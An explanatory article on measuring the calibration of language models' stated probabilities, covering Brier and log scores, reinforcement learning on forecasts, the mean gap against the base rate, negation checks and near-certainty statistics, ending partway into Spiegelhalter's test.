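# Calibration of language models' stated probabilities and the statistics that reveal it

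## What a stated probability is and when it is calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The idea developed in meteorology. Brier (1950) proposed a score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and economists and psychologists later applied the same tools to other kinds of judgment.

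The forecaster can also be a language model. It will write a number when asked how likely a candidate is to win an election, or how sure it is of the answer it has just given. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether a reader can treat a model's "70%" as a 70% chance. Anyone making that comparison has to choose the number carefully, because a language model has more than one.

### Stated probabilities, token probabilities and agreement

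A stated probability is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that a language model writes in its answer. The model generates this number as it does the rest of the text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The stated probability is different from the probabilities the model uses to generate text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of that exact answer. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower merely because of their length.

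The distinction goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which compares three kinds of probability. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-3 is given 952 − 55 and answers 897. The *verbalized* probability is the "61%" the model writes after its answer. The *answer logit* is the normalized log-probability of the string "897". The *indirect logit* is the log-probability of the token "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is true or false. The answer logit and the indirect logit are both token probabilities. The paper does not include agreement among repeated samples, which researchers now also use as a measure.

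Agreement among sampled answers has an advantage over the probability of a string, which mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" divide one answer's probability among themselves, so each can have a low probability even if the model never names another city. To avoid this, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers, reduces each to a short canonical form, and uses the share of the largest group as the confidence. If seven of ten samples reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The paper finds that this share matches accuracy well for base models (models with pre-training only) that answer in a word or a sentence, but not reliably for models with later instruction tuning or for answers that follow step-by-step reasoning.

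A model's stated confidence and its answer logit can have different errors on the same answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on problems with several correct answers. The mean squared error was 22.0% for the stated confidence and 37.4% for the answer logit. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence had the higher error, at 15.5% compared with 10.4%.

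Later comparisons also disagree. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that the stated probabilities of the chat models of the time were usually better calibrated than their underlying probabilities. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE, roughly the average distance between confidence and accuracy) was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the estimated underlying probabilities. But for Claude 1 on science questions, the error was higher for stated confidence, at 0.265 against 0.216. Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples.

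Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer one reason why such studies conflict. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Across five open models and four datasets, the mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. A comparison of the two therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt used to measure token probability.

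The names of these measures can also mislead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes a "token probability" from the digits that could come next once the model has begun to write its confidence as "0." If the digit 7 has probability 0.6 and the digit 8 has 0.4, the formula gives 0.79 (it uses the midpoints 0.75 and 0.85), while a reader would most likely see a number that starts with 0.7. Its "self-consistency" score is the average stated confidence within the majority group of answers, not the size of that group. People reading a model's answer don't see its token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users rely on what the model states and how it behaves, regardless of its token probabilities.

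### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

A model may state a probability for an event in the world. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether US consumer prices would rise at least 4.0% year over year in the report for March 2026. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the model has no influence on which. A model may also state the probability that its own answer is correct, as GPT-3 does with its answer 897. Then *Y* is 1 if the answer is right, and the model has produced both the probability and the answer it refers to.

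In a set of forecasting questions, the base rate is the share that resolve yes. It depends only on the questions, so training the model cannot change it. In the 965 held-out questions of Turtel and colleagues, it was 28.5%. When a model instead states its confidence in its own answers, the base rate is the model's accuracy, which training can change. This difference matters when comparing two versions of a model, because a version that answers more accurately must also state higher confidence, on average, to stay calibrated.

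Low probabilities also mean different things for events and for a model's own answers. A 2% chance for an event is as strong a claim as 98%, whereas a 2% probability on a model's own answer almost amounts to withdrawing it. For own answers, "overconfident" simply means that confidence exceeds accuracy. The word is awkward for events, because a forecast of 0.02 that should have been 0.2 is both too sure and too low. "Over-extreme" is a better term for forecasts that are farther from one half than the outcomes justify.

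Stating confidence well is also a separate skill from answering well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence in their own answers and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

For either kind of question the definition is the same. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value *p* that the model states,

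$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{stated } p) = p.$$

If a model's stated probabilities are calibrated, 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 should come true. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so checking it requires data on both.

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and it can refute a stated probability only if that probability is 0 or 1. If a model states 70% and the event doesn't happen, the miss is consistent with calibration, because a calibrated forecaster misses three times in ten at that level. Ten cases help only a little. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. With a hundred such events, fifty or fewer will happen less than once in ten thousand tries, so that result would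 be strong evidence against the forecaster. These calculations assume that the events are independent. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that surveys that plot calibration are useless unless the analyst considers how the questions are related. A hundred questions that all depend on one election provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions.

Dawid argued in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that forecasts can be checked for calibration without assuming a true probability for each event. One can collect the days on which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained. The result can depend on which forecasts are included. The fine-tuned GPT-3 of Lin and colleagues was much better calibrated on the kind of arithmetic it had trained on, where its median accuracy was 21%, than on problems with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was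 65% and its stated confidence was too low.

### The Brier score and the log score

Frequencies take many cases to measure. A scoring rule instead assigns a number to each forecast as soon as the outcome is in, and the average over a set lets an evaluator compare forecasters who answered the same questions. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, the two most common rules are

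$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y=1\\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y=0. \end{cases}$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. A forecast of 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; the corresponding log scores are 0.36 and 1.20. The two scores diverge when a forecast near 0 or 1 is wrong. If the forecast is 0.99 and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score is 4.6 and has no maximum.

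Brier summed the squared error over "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. The sign also varies. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, while work on training usually negates the score and maximizes it as a reward.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who thinks the chance is *q* gets the best expected score by stating *q* and nothing else. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. The event happens with probability *q*, so the expected score of stating *p* is

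$$\begin{aligned} E &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\ &= p^2 - 2pq + q \\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q). \end{aligned}$$

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only at *p* = *q*. Stating 0.9 when the chance is 0.8 therefore adds 0.01 to the average penalty.

The absolute error |*p* − *y*| lacks this property. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), a straight line in *p*, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is 0.6 minimizes it by stating 1. Under the Brier score, that forecaster would expect a worse score from stating 1 than from stating 0.6. Brier told his fellow meteorologists that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fools only himself.

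### How reinforcement learning on forecasts works

A proper score can also serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely, and a forecast's reward depends on the outcome. Turtel and colleagues give the model a question and news from before a cutoff date. The model makes eight separate attempts, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and a stated probability at the end. A program scores each rollout against what actually happened and subtracts the group's average score. The update then makes rollouts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. This is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose standard form also divides by the spread of the group's scores. A rollout without a readable probability also needs a reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) sets it at −1, the same as for the worst possible forecast.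 *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a softer option of −0.25, which a forecast of 0.5 receives whatever the outcome.

The model has to learn the right probability from the average of many outcomes, because nobody gives it that number directly. Suppose four rollouts state 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rollout at 0.8 earns a reward 0.055 above the group's average and the one at 0.6 earns 0.065 below it, so the update pushes the stated probability up. If the event does not happen, the rollout at 0.6 is 0.135 above average and the one at 0.8 is 0.145 below, so the update pushes it down. Over many similar questions of which 70% resolve yes, these pushes nearly cancel, with the rollouts at 0.6 and 0.8 both ending up 0.005 below the group's average and the two at 0.7 ending up 0.005 above it.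 To track this effect, developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and ask each one the same questions. *FutureWorld* did this after each of eight days of training, with a fixed set of 500 questions.

### Four forecasters

We can see what a statistic detects by using an artificial example in which the true chances are known. The example has 1,000 questions in three groups: 400 with a true chance of 0.2 of resolving yes, 200 with a chance of 0.5, and 400 with a chance of 0.8. The outcomes match these chances exactly, so 80, 100 and 320 questions resolve yes, 500 in all. Four forecasters can tell the groups apart, though one doesn't use this information, and each gives the same answer to every question within a group.

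| Forecaster | States for the groups at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.178 | 0.539 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Shifted | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.188 | 0.571 |
| Exaggerating | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 | 0.204 | 0.777 |

The Brier column follows from the last line of the proof. The average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the 1,000 questions is 0.178, and no forecaster with this information can beat that. The rest of each score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the true chance. The shifted forecaster is off by 0.1 on every question, which adds 0.010 to its score. The exaggerating forecaster is off by 0.18 on 800 questions, which adds 0.026.

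Both scores rank the accurate forecaster first and the shifted one second. The Brier score ranks the constant forecaster last of the four, even though it is perfectly calibrated, since it always states 0.5 and half of the questions resolve yes. The log score instead ranks the exaggerating forecaster last because it penalizes confident misses heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

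The faults need different corrections. Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would correct the shifted forecaster, and moving the extreme forecasts back toward one half would correct the exaggerating one, but no adjustment to its 0.5 would help the constant one. An evaluator of a real model sees only 1,000 stated probabilities and 1,000 outcomes, not the three groups or the true chances. The evaluator therefore needs a statistic, computed from only those probabilities and outcomes, that can distinguish the four forecasters.

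## The mean predicted probability compared with the base rate

The simplest statistic of this kind needs only two averages. The mean gap is the average stated probability minus the base rate of the same questions:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

If a model's forecasts average 0.60 and half of the questions resolve yes, the mean gap is +0.10. For a calibrated forecaster the expected gap is zero. The overall chance of a yes is the average of the chances at each stated probability, and calibration makes each of those chances equal to the stated probability:

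$$P(Y=1) = E\big[P(Y=1 \mid \text{stated } p)\big] = E[p].$$

Statisticians call this requirement calibration-in-the-large. It is weaker than calibration itself, because it concerns only the average.

In a finite set, luck moves the gap away from zero even for a calibrated forecaster. An outcome that happens with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so if the questions are independent, the standard error of the gap under calibration is

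$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For the accurate forecaster in the example of four, the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.178, so the standard error is about 0.013 on 1,000 questions and 0.042 on 100. A gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely if the forecaster is calibrated, but on 100 questions a forecaster's probabilities could be eight percentage points too high on average and still fall within that limit.

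### Errors that cancel

The table shows the mean gap for each of the four forecasters. Its last column leaves out the 400 questions with a true chance of 0.8, which lowers the base rate to 0.30.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast, all 1,000 questions | Gap, all 1,000 questions (base rate 0.50) | Gap, remaining 600 questions (base rate 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | +0.20 |
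| Shifted | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Exaggerating | 0.50 | 0 | −0.12 |

On the full set, the mean gap detects only the shifted forecaster, whose gap is almost eight standard errors. The exaggerating forecaster is 0.18 too low on 400 questions and 0.18 too high on another 400, so its errors cancel in the mean. The constant forecaster passes because it is calibrated on this set, and the mean gap doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

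Real models also make errors in opposite directions. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) reports GPT-4's probabilities for 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events that GPT-4 put at 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened 60–75% of the time. These errors offset each other in the gap between the mean predicted probability and the base rate.

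The standard error can also mislead when forecasts are too extreme. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.98 imply little random variation in the outcomes, so the exaggerating forecaster's standard error on 1,000 questions is only 0.008, while the true chances imply a spread of 0.013. If we drew the outcomes at random from the true chances, the gap between the mean forecast and the base rate would exceed two of those standard errors in almost a quarter of the draws. An evaluator would then mistake exaggeration for a lean towards yes or no.

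In the last column, the constant forecaster seems to lean towards yes on the smaller set and the exaggerating one towards no, although none of the forecasters changed its answers. When most questions resolve no, a cautious model that stays close to 0.5 will have a positive gap. A lean is more credible if it appears both on sets with low base rates and on sets with high ones, as it would for the shifted forecaster.

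### What a positive gap means

A positive gap on event questions means the model gives "yes" more probability than the outcomes justify. When the model states the probability that its own answers are correct, a positive gap means it is overconfident. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that the two tasks have different ideals. A perfect solver of mathematical problems would always be right and always state a confidence of 1.0, whereas events have some randomness that no forecaster can remove.

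If two checkpoints forecast the same events, the base rate is the same for both, so the change in the gap (the mean forecast minus the base rate) equals the change in the mean forecast. If the first checkpoint averages 0.41 and the second 0.31, the gap falls by exactly 0.10 however the questions resolved, and luck in the outcomes adds no noise to that figure. The outcomes are needed only to judge whether the lower mean is closer to the truth.

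For a model's own answers, the gap can change without any change in stated confidence. If confidence averages 0.80 at both checkpoints while accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. An evaluator who reports only the gap would credit the model with better judgment of its answers, when it has only become better at answering. (Measured gaps of this second kind belong with the training runs that produced them.)

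### Negating the question

A model may lean towards yes on event questions because of its beliefs about the world or because it tends to give high probabilities to whatever the question describes. An evaluator can separate the two by also asking each question in negated form. If a model overrates the chance that a government will fall and reasons consistently, it will underrate the chance that the government will survive, so the gap between its mean prediction and the base rate will change sign. If the model favours yes regardless of the question, it will overrate both.

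The shifted forecaster states 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three groups. If those numbers are its beliefs, it will answer the negated questions with 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and its gap will be −0.10. If it instead adds 0.1 to every true chance, it will answer the negated questions with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and its gap will still be +0.10.

Real models can mix the two. The base rates of the original and negated questions add up to 1, so the two gaps satisfy

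$$\text{gap}_{\text{original}} + \text{gap}_{\text{negated}} = \text{mean of } \big[p(A) + p(\text{not } A)\big] - 1 .$$

Half the sum of the two gaps is the part of the lean that persists when the questions are negated, and half their difference is the part that reverses. An evaluator can calculate the sum, and therefore the persistent part, before any question has resolved. Measuring the reversing part requires outcomes. The reversing part also includes caution, since a model that answers 0.5 to both versions of a question gives probabilities that sum to 1 and so has no persistent part.

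*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests consistency using the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. In one pair of questions, a model gives the probability that women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and the probability that they will make up half or less. The negated question has to cover every remaining case, or a consistent model could fail the test.

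Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that some tolerance is also necessary, because a forecaster may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a pair as a failure only if it is at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6. Their score is the same for 0.5 and 0.6 as for 0.5 and 0.4, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster leans in one direction. To find a lean, the evaluator has to keep the sign of each inconsistency and average over many pairs, so that random variation cancels out.

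### "Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd"

The best-known report of a lean towards yes concerns models from 2023. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, took 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament that ran on the forecasting platform Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. The topics ranged from interest rates and literary prizes to Indian air quality. Within 48 hours of each question's opening, the researchers put it three times to each of twelve models:

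- GPT-4, with and without Bing search, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct
- Claude 2
- PaLM 2, both directly and through Google's chatbot Bard
- Llama-2-70B and Solar-0-70B
- Falcon-180B, Coral, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat

Their main interest was accuracy. The median of the models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human forecasts, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that a crowd of models performs much worse than an active prediction market, and attributes the contrast with the earlier result to the stronger human benchmark. Market traders react to each other and to new information, whereas the earlier benchmark was closer to a panel of separate judgments.

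The 1,007 pooled forecasts had a mean of 57.35% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. The mean gap is therefore +0.12. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have a counterpart to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the mean is significantly above 50%, with a *t* statistic of 86.20 on 1,006 degrees of freedom. The published mean and standard deviation give a *t* of about 11 for that comparison and about 87 for a comparison with zero, so the paper probably tested the mean against zero by mistake. Even the smaller *t* treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent, and it tests the mean against 50%, which is not the base rate.

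The gap depends on only 31 outcomes. The formula gives a standard error between 0.08 and 0.09, so the gap is at most about one and a half standard errors. Calibrated forecasts would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in six or seven such tournaments. The study gives a reason to look for a lean towards yes, but on its own it cannot establish one. It also cannot show whether such a lean would come from habit or belief, because the models saw each question only as Metaculus had worded it.

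### The lean in later models

Later data from Metaculus showed a similar pattern at first. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that a team of the best bots in the platform's tournament for the third quarter of 2024 tended to overestimate how often events would happen. One quarter later, Metaculus described its top bot as well calibrated. But the first result came from a team of nine bots and the second from a single bot, so the change may reflect the selection of bots as much as any progress.

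*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives firmer evidence because its sample is larger. It put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models, two of which date from 2024. The mean predicted probability exceeded the base rate by 0.118 for GPT-4o, 0.071 for Claude Sonnet and 0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 568 independent questions, the standard error of this gap is at most 0.021 whatever the forecasts were, so even the smallest gap is more than three standard errors from zero. Each model's ECE was close to its gap (0.115, 0.079 and 0.149 respectively), so most of the error was in one direction.

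Spiro asked about events as far back as 2019, and the models may have known some outcomes from their training data. He flagged 27% of the questions for possible leakage because all three models gave extreme probabilities and were right. Known outcomes add almost nothing to the gap between the mean predicted probability and the base rate, so leakage would make the models' bias look smaller than it is.

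The gap can be much larger for small models, and it depends on the news they are given. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, of which 15% resolved yes. The model's mean forecast was 0.33 from the question alone (a gap of +0.18) and 0.49 when it also received news articles (+0.34). With news, the mean fell to 0.39 (+0.24) when the prompt stressed base rates and the articles were filtered more strictly.

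Lu and Zhang call this an optimism bias. But a forecaster who always answered 0.5 on these questions would have a gap of +0.35, so a model that gives probabilities near 0.5 when the news is inconclusive would have a similar gap. Negating the questions would separate the two explanations. The cautious model would still average about 0.5, and with a base rate of 85%, its gap would be negative.

The gap between the mean forecast and the base rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) prompts the model to start from how often similar events occur. When questions ask whether something will change, either instruction can lower the mean forecast without changing the model's weights.

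*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) directly measures the part that persists under negation in more recent models. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of its opposite, such as passing and not passing an exam. They then added the two percentages and subtracted 100. The result was positive for 14 models, including GPT-5.4 (+10.0), Gemini Pro 3.1 (+4.2) and GLM-4.7-flash (+16.6, the highest), and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the models repeated it and the effect disappeared.

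Since each value covers two questions, +10 means an average lean of five percentage points per question, which is noticeable but smaller than any of Spiro's gaps. The studies used different models and questions, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure how much of Spiro's gap was due to habit.

The statistic measures a tendency to rate whatever the question describes too high or too low. Cho and Koshiyama call positive values optimism, but the name doesn't fit, because the sum stays the same if the good and bad outcomes are swapped, so it doesn't measure which one a model favours. A consistent optimist who gives success 80% and failure 20% scores zero. Their example of a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, which their scale classes as pessimism.

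Their most useful result about training comes from comparing eleven base models with their chat versions. The statistic fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. For Qwen3-8B it went from +16.1 to +2.1, and for Llama-3.2-3B from −6.4 to +18.7. Post-training can therefore remove a lean towards yes or create one, so a finished model's lean is not simply inherited from pre-training text.

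*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports the opposite bias, toward the word "no", in five models that classified English legal texts. GPT-4o chose the second of two options 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the wording was neutral, but answered "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first option was correct. Braun then asked whether the model *disagreed* with the first option, and concluded that the bias toward "no" persisted in four of the five models.

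His counts suggest instead that the models became more likely to reject the first option, whether they had to say "no" or "yes" to do so. In the last version, "yes" meant the second option, and GPT-4o said yes 1,918 times, again more than 1,265. The other four models also chose the second option more often than under neutral wording. A preference for the word "no" would not produce this pattern. The study also covers one-word classifications, so it is weak evidence against a lean in stated probabilities.

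### Small, hand-picked and shifted question sets

The base rate of a small set of questions can change a lot by chance. If three more of the 31 questions in the Silicon Crowd study had resolved yes, the gap would have dropped from 0.12 to less than 0.03. The standard error already allows for this, because it describes how far the base rate of these questions could have strayed from the forecasts by luck. But it assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of four that always resolve together, the true standard error is twice as large.

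Hand-picking questions causes a different problem, and its effect depends on what the person choosing them knew. If someone picks long shots using evidence the forecaster also has, a forecaster who uses that evidence well will give them low probabilities, and the gap will stay near zero. Choosing questions with knowledge of their outcomes can create a gap even for that forecaster. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions written from news articles would mostly resolve yes, because articles tend to report what happened. To reduce this bias, they had a language model change key entities in the questions while keeping the theme.

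If an editor removes half of the accurate forecaster's 500 questions that resolved no, the base rate of the remaining 750 rises to 0.67, while the mean forecast rises only to 0.55. The gap is −0.12, or almost eight standard errors, even though every forecast equaled the true chance. Adding more questions chosen the same way would not remove the gap, because the editor's selection causes it.

The same distinction matters when a model's test questions have a different base rate from its training questions. If only the mix of easy yeses, easy noes and uncertain cases has changed, a model that can tell them apart needs no correction. The accurate forecaster's gap, for example, stayed at zero when the base rate fell from 0.50 to 0.30. A model that has learned only the training base rate will keep predicting it, so its gap will equal the difference between the two rates. It may also lose any improvement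 in score that came from learning that rate.

But the same evidence can also imply a different chance of yes on the test than in training. Suppose that half of the training questions resolve yes but only 15% of the test questions do, while each kind of evidence remains as common among the yeses, and as common among the noes, as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of yes given any piece of evidence are multiplied by 0.15/0.85, so evidence that implied a probability of 0.8 in training implies about 0.41 on the test. A model that still states 0.8 will have a positive gap on the test, even if it was calibrated in training and has no general bias towards yes. An evaluator can check for this by also measuring the gap on held-out questions from the training source. If the gap is near zero there, the change of questions is the likelier cause.

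## The share of answers given with near-certainty

The mean gap misses the exaggerating forecaster because its errors cancel. Counting near-certain answers avoids this problem, since a report of 0.02 and a report of 0.98 add to the same count. For a cut-off *c*, the share of extreme reports is

$$s(c) = \frac{\text{number of reports with } p \le c \text{ or } p \ge 1-c}{n}.$$

With a cut-off of 0.05, the share is 80% for the exaggerating forecaster and zero for the other three. Other cut-offs give different results.

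| Forecaster | Cut-off 0.01 | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.10 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Exaggerating | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a cut-off of 0.01, the exaggerating forecaster looks as moderate as the accurate one, because its forecasts never go below 0.02 or above 0.98. With a cut-off of 0.20, both have a share of 80%. An evaluator who picks the cut-off after seeing the forecasts could make either forecaster look reckless or harmless, so it is safer to fix the cut-off in advance or report the share at several cut-offs.

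Near-certainty is justified on easy questions, so a high share does not by itself show that a model is overconfident. If 900 of 1,000 questions have true chances of 0.01 or 0.99, a calibrated forecaster who can tell which is which will have a share of at least 90%. A model that rates its own answers to simple sums can also have a high share without being overconfident. When the share rises between two checkpoints, the model may have learned to answer more questions or to use evidence better, or training may have moved its forecasts closer to 0 or 1 without any gain in knowledge. An evaluator needs the outcomes to distinguish between these explanations.

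### A ceiling set by the base rate

Sometimes the base rate is enough. Suppose a forecaster puts a share *s* of its reports at 0.95 or above. If it is calibrated, at least 95% of those cases come true, and they can't outnumber all the cases that come true. With *b* for the base rate,

$$0.95\,s \le b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le \frac{b}{0.95}.$$

A calibrated model that is right 40% of the time can give at most 42% of its answers at 95% confidence or more. A model that gives 70% of its answers at that level must be right at least 66.5% of the time to be calibrated. The limit rises with accuracy, from 63% of answers for a model that is right 60% of the time to almost 95% for one that is right 90% of the time.

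For events, the share of reports at 0.05 or less has a matching ceiling of (1 − *b*)/0.95. Of the held-out questions of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% resolved yes, so a calibrated forecaster could put at most 30% of its reports at 0.95 or above and at most 75% at 0.05 or below. The two ceilings always add up to more than 100%, so they never limit the total share of extreme reports. The exaggerating forecaster also stays within its ceiling of 53% for reports of 0.95 and above, since it puts 40% of its reports at 0.98.

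A forecaster that exceeds the ceiling always has a positive mean gap as well. In the example of the model with 40% accuracy, the mean confidence is at least 0.665, so the gap is at least +0.265. The ceiling is therefore most useful when a publication reports accuracy and a histogram of confidence but not the mean confidence.

### The error rate among near-certain answers

A more sensitive check is to count how often the extreme reports are wrong. The exaggerating forecaster makes 800 such reports. Of the 400 events it puts at 0.02, 80 happen, and of the 400 it puts at 0.98, 80 don't. That is 160 errors (20%), when 16 (2%) would be expected if its stated probabilities were accurate. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 17% to 23%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

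The error rate among near-certain answers should be compared with the average error rate implied by the stated probabilities, not with the cut-off. A model that gives 0.99 and is wrong 4% of the time stays within a 5% limit but makes four times as many errors as its probabilities imply. It also helps to count answers near 0 and near 1 separately, because a model may be reliable at one end and unreliable at the other.

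An error rate estimated from only a few near-certain answers is imprecise. Three errors in 50 answers give a rate of 6%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The estimate is also uncertain when there are no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. Twenty correct answers in a row are thus compatible with an error rate of nearly 15%. An evaluator needs about 60 correct answers in a row to rule out a rate above 5%, and about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

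Errors in the recorded outcomes also matter more near certainty than elsewhere on the scale. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyses this problem for the log score. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster that correctly states 0.999 will seem to be wrong 1.1% of the time, eleven times the 0.1% implied by its forecast. Evaluators should therefore check how the questions resolved before blaming the model for a few misses at 99.9%.

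### The Brier score a forecaster promises

The error rate depends on the cut-off and ignores the less certain reports. We can use every report, without a cut-off, by comparing the forecaster's Brier score with its promised score. The promised score is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), which would be the expected Brier score if the stated probabilities were the true chances. The table adds a fifth forecaster, a cautious one that states 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the groups with true chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column is a test statistic explained below.

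| Forecaster | Promised Brier score | Actual Brier score | Actual minus promised | Spiegelhalter's *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | undefined |
| Shifted | 0.168 | 0.188 | +0.020 | 3.2 |
| Exaggerating | 0.066 | 0.204 | +0.138 | 36.4 |
| Cautious | 0.242 | 0.210 | −0.032 | −11.5 |

The exaggerating forecaster's probabilities imply a score of 0.066, which would be excellent, but its actual score is 0.204. The cautious forecaster scores better than its probabilities imply, because forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 imply more misses than occur. The sign of the difference between the actual and implied scores therefore usually distinguishes over-extreme forecasts from overly cautious ones, though a lean towards yes or no can also produce a difference, as it does for the shifted forecaster.

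For a single forecast, the difference simplifies to

$$(p-y)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p).$$

The first factor is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and the second gives that difference more weight the farther the probability is from one half. At a stated probability of 0.98, a correct answer contributes −0.019 and a wrong answer +0.941. One wrong answer therefore cancels 49 correct ones, which is the ratio expected from a calibrated model at 98%.

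### Spiegelhalter's test

The statistician David Spiegelhalter turned this difference into a significance test in 1986. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the formula as

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

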